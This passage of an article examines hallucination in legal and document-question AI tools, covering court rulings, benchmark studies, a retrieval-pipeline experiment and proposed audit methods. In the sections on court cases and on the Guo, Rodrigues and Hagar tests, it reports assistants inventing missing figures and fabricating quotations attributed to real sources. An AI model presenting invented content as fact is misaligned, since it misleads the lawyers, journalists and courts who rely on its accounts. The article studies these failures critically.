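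Courts have since found similar errors. In *U.S. v. Farris*, a US appeals court found in April 2026 that a brief contained false quotations from real authorities. A lawyer's staff had prepared the brief with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes the ruling. In the English case *Cork v. Smith*, a law firm quoted an insolvency rule as giving the court a power, but the judge could not find that power in the rule. The firm told the judge that the quoted wording summarised several subrules. Mondaq's *A Message To (Young) Lawyers* attributes the error to a young lawyer's reliance on AI.

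In both cases, invented words were attributed to a real source, as happens when a model fabricates text from a heading. But a model can also misquote a page it has in full or a well-known rule it recalls from memory. Auditors cannot tell from the false wording alone which of these happened.

A test by Anna Guo and Arthur Souza Rodrigues comes closer to the table-of-contents problem. They gave six assistants, including NotebookLM, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, contract work with some details missing. According to LLRX, when the missing detail was a blacked-out liability cap, AI made up an answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. A redacted figure is like a heading without text because the surrounding clause shows that the information exists. LLRX reports no failure rates, and the test used 2024 models.

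### Later tests of legal products

The publishers disputed the Stanford results. Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found a lower rate, but neither company has published the data behind its objections, according to the legal technology blog that LLRX quotes. The audit did not cover the companies' newer products, Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, and CoCounsel, which Thomson Reuters released in August 2025.

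Later studies do not fill this gap. LLRX summarises three of them:

- Vals AI tested three other legal tools and ChatGPT with web search in July 2025. The legal tools were 78–81% accurate, ChatGPT 80% and human lawyers 69%. These are accuracy scores, so the remaining fifth is not a fabrication rate.
- Munir and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI alongside four general chatbots in 2024 and found that questions with false premises greatly increased hallucination. In the Stanford audit, by contrast, the tools were most accurate on such questions. LLRX gives no separate result for Lexis+ AI, so the chatbots may account for the difference.
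- Schwarcz and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 127 law students. Those using Vincent AI, a retrieval-based tool, made about as many hallucination errors as those using no AI. Students using OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval introduced more. This trial measured the errors left in the students' finished work, after they had had a chance to correct the tool.

Counts of court cases are a poor substitute for an audit. They can't be turned into a failure rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles* cites a database of nearly 2,000 cases worldwide involving AI errors. Keckley (2026) reports in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that the number of new cases fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. The tools may have improved, or lawyers may have checked their work more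 carefully.

### Tracing errors to the parts of a pipeline

In *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, Kim and Lee (2025) built their own pipeline at KAIST, a South Korean university, instead of auditing a finished product. This let them change one part at a time. They used 1,039 questions that citizens had sent to the finance ministry, along with the officials' answers.

A search component picked 200 passages of law, a second component reranked them, and a model answered from the top 20. Three search methods, two rerankers and two models gave 12 combinations. For 52–56% of questions, the search found none of the laws that the officials had cited, partly because citizens describe their problems in everyday words that statutes don't use.

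GPT-4o judged each answer against the official one, twice, with the order reversed. It marked an answer "inconclusive" if the two verdicts differed.

| Answering model | Correct | Incorrect | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 10% | 49% | 41% |
| GPT-4o, with retrieval | 13–14% | 41–43% | 43–46% |
| EXAONE 3.5, no retrieval | 10% | 59% | 32% |
| EXAONE 3.5, with retrieval | 11–14% | 24–28% | 60–61% |

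Retrieval cut EXAONE's incorrect answers by more than half, but most of that drop was offset by a rise in inconclusive answers. Kim and Lee prompted both models to explain what further legal information they needed if the supplied text was insufficient, but GPT-4o's answers were still clearly wrong more than 40% of the time. The study does not report how often the models abstained because the text was insufficient.

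To find out which part of the pipeline mattered, they fitted a statistical model to each combination:

log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × coverage + β₂ × ranking

P is the probability of a correct answer. Coverage is the share of relevant laws among the 200 passages, and ranking measures how near the top of the final 20 they appear. Both range from 0 to 1. In one GPT-4o combination, going from the worst possible ranking to the best multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about five. Better ranking was also associated with fewer incorrect answers in all six GPT-4o combinations.

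Kim and Lee also conclude that finding more of the relevant law can make answers worse by overloading the model. Their design does not support this explanation, because the model received 20 passages regardless of how many relevant laws the search found. The statistical evidence is also weak, since only four of the 36 coverage effects they tested were significant and chance alone would produce about two.

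GPT-4o also assigned a cause to each wrong answer. It attributed about 72% of its own wrong answers to misinterpretation of the law and about 27% to retrieval. But it was given only the question and the two answers, not the retrieved text, so it could not determine whether the model had received the relevant law. It also counted any answer that relied on a nonexistent law as a retrieval error, even if the model had invented the law. Since the search missed the relevant law for more than half of the questions, the 27% may well be too low.

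### Three assistants on a reporter's documents

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested general-purpose assistants on a journalist's task. They collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked five questions, from very broad to very specific, and repeated each with 10, 100 and all 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted no more than 100 documents, so it gave 10 responses and the others gave 15 each.

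| Tool (mid-2025) | How it handled the documents | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | Searched the uploaded files | 4 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Received all of the text at once | 6 of 15 |
| NotebookLM | Searched the files and cited passages | 2 of 15 |

The paper swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but both rates come to 40%. Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's lower rate to its citations. But with so few responses, the difference could be due to chance. Differences in the tools' models and search methods could also explain it.

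Gemini received every supplied document in full, up to about 923,000 tokens, so missing text cannot explain its errors. A developer who removed every heading whose text was not loaded would still see errors of this kind.

The researchers do not report error rates for each number of documents, but they say that ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated at every sample size on a question comparing two named documents that were in every sample. Supplying fewer documents did not prevent the errors on that question.

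Most errors were overconfident interpretations. The tools described an article's intended audience without support in the text, or restated a senator's opinion as fact. But the paper's conclusion that models "don't invent facts" goes too far, because several of the errors contained fabricated quotations, and ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim absent from the source it cited. A single author graded all the responses, and judging whether an interpretation goes beyond its source leaves more room for disagreement than checking a quotation.

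### How an outsider could test for headings

An audit of a finished product does not show which defence is working. Lexis+ AI might outperform Westlaw because of its search, its model, its prompt or its checks. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents the tools had retrieved but not which passages reached the model, so they could not always tell whether a model had ignored a key sentence or never received it.

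An auditor who cannot see the model's input could still test products that accept uploads by controlling the document. The auditor would write a private manual, delete the text of one section, and upload two versions, one that still lists the section in its table of contents and one that does not. If the assistant invented the section's content much more often with the first version, the listing would be the likely cause. Developers' tests with a missing file don't compare the same document with and without the heading. This method would not work on legal research tools, because an outsider cannot edit their databases.

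### Are 80% of deployed systems exposed?

On HackerNoon, Chudinov estimates that more than 80% of deployed RAG systems are affected. He bases this on common practice, arguing that developers normally add a table of contents and section summaries for context, that the loaded text is only part of the document, and that users will ask about the rest. He applies the percentage to a forecast that companies will spend over $40 billion on RAG by 2028, and concludes that billions of dollars' worth of systems are exposed.

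His first premise is doubtful, because many retrieval systems label each chunk only with its own heading and do not give the answering model a full outline. Agents that navigate by outline fit his description better, but nobody has published a count of how many deployed systems work that way. The market forecast does not support the premise, because spending does not show how a system assembles its input.

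Even with an accurate exposure figure, estimating a failure rate requires knowing how often users ask about sections whose text is missing and how often models fabricate the answers. Suppose that 80% of systems show headings without text, that 5% of their users' questions concern those sections, and that the models fabricate answers to 50% of these. If all systems handled equal numbers of questions, models would fabricate answers to 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2% of all questions. The 5% and 50% are invented, and the result depends on them as much as on the 80%.

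Testing the estimate would require the exact inputs that deployed systems send to their models. Researchers could ask a random sample of companies for logs and count the systems whose inputs contain headings without the matching text. With 200 systems, the margin of error on a figure of 80% would be about six percentage points. Companies may refuse to share logs that contain confidential documents, but they could run a counting program themselves and report only the totals. The logs would also show how often users ask about sections that the model has not received. Researchers could also inspect the default settings of popular RAG software.
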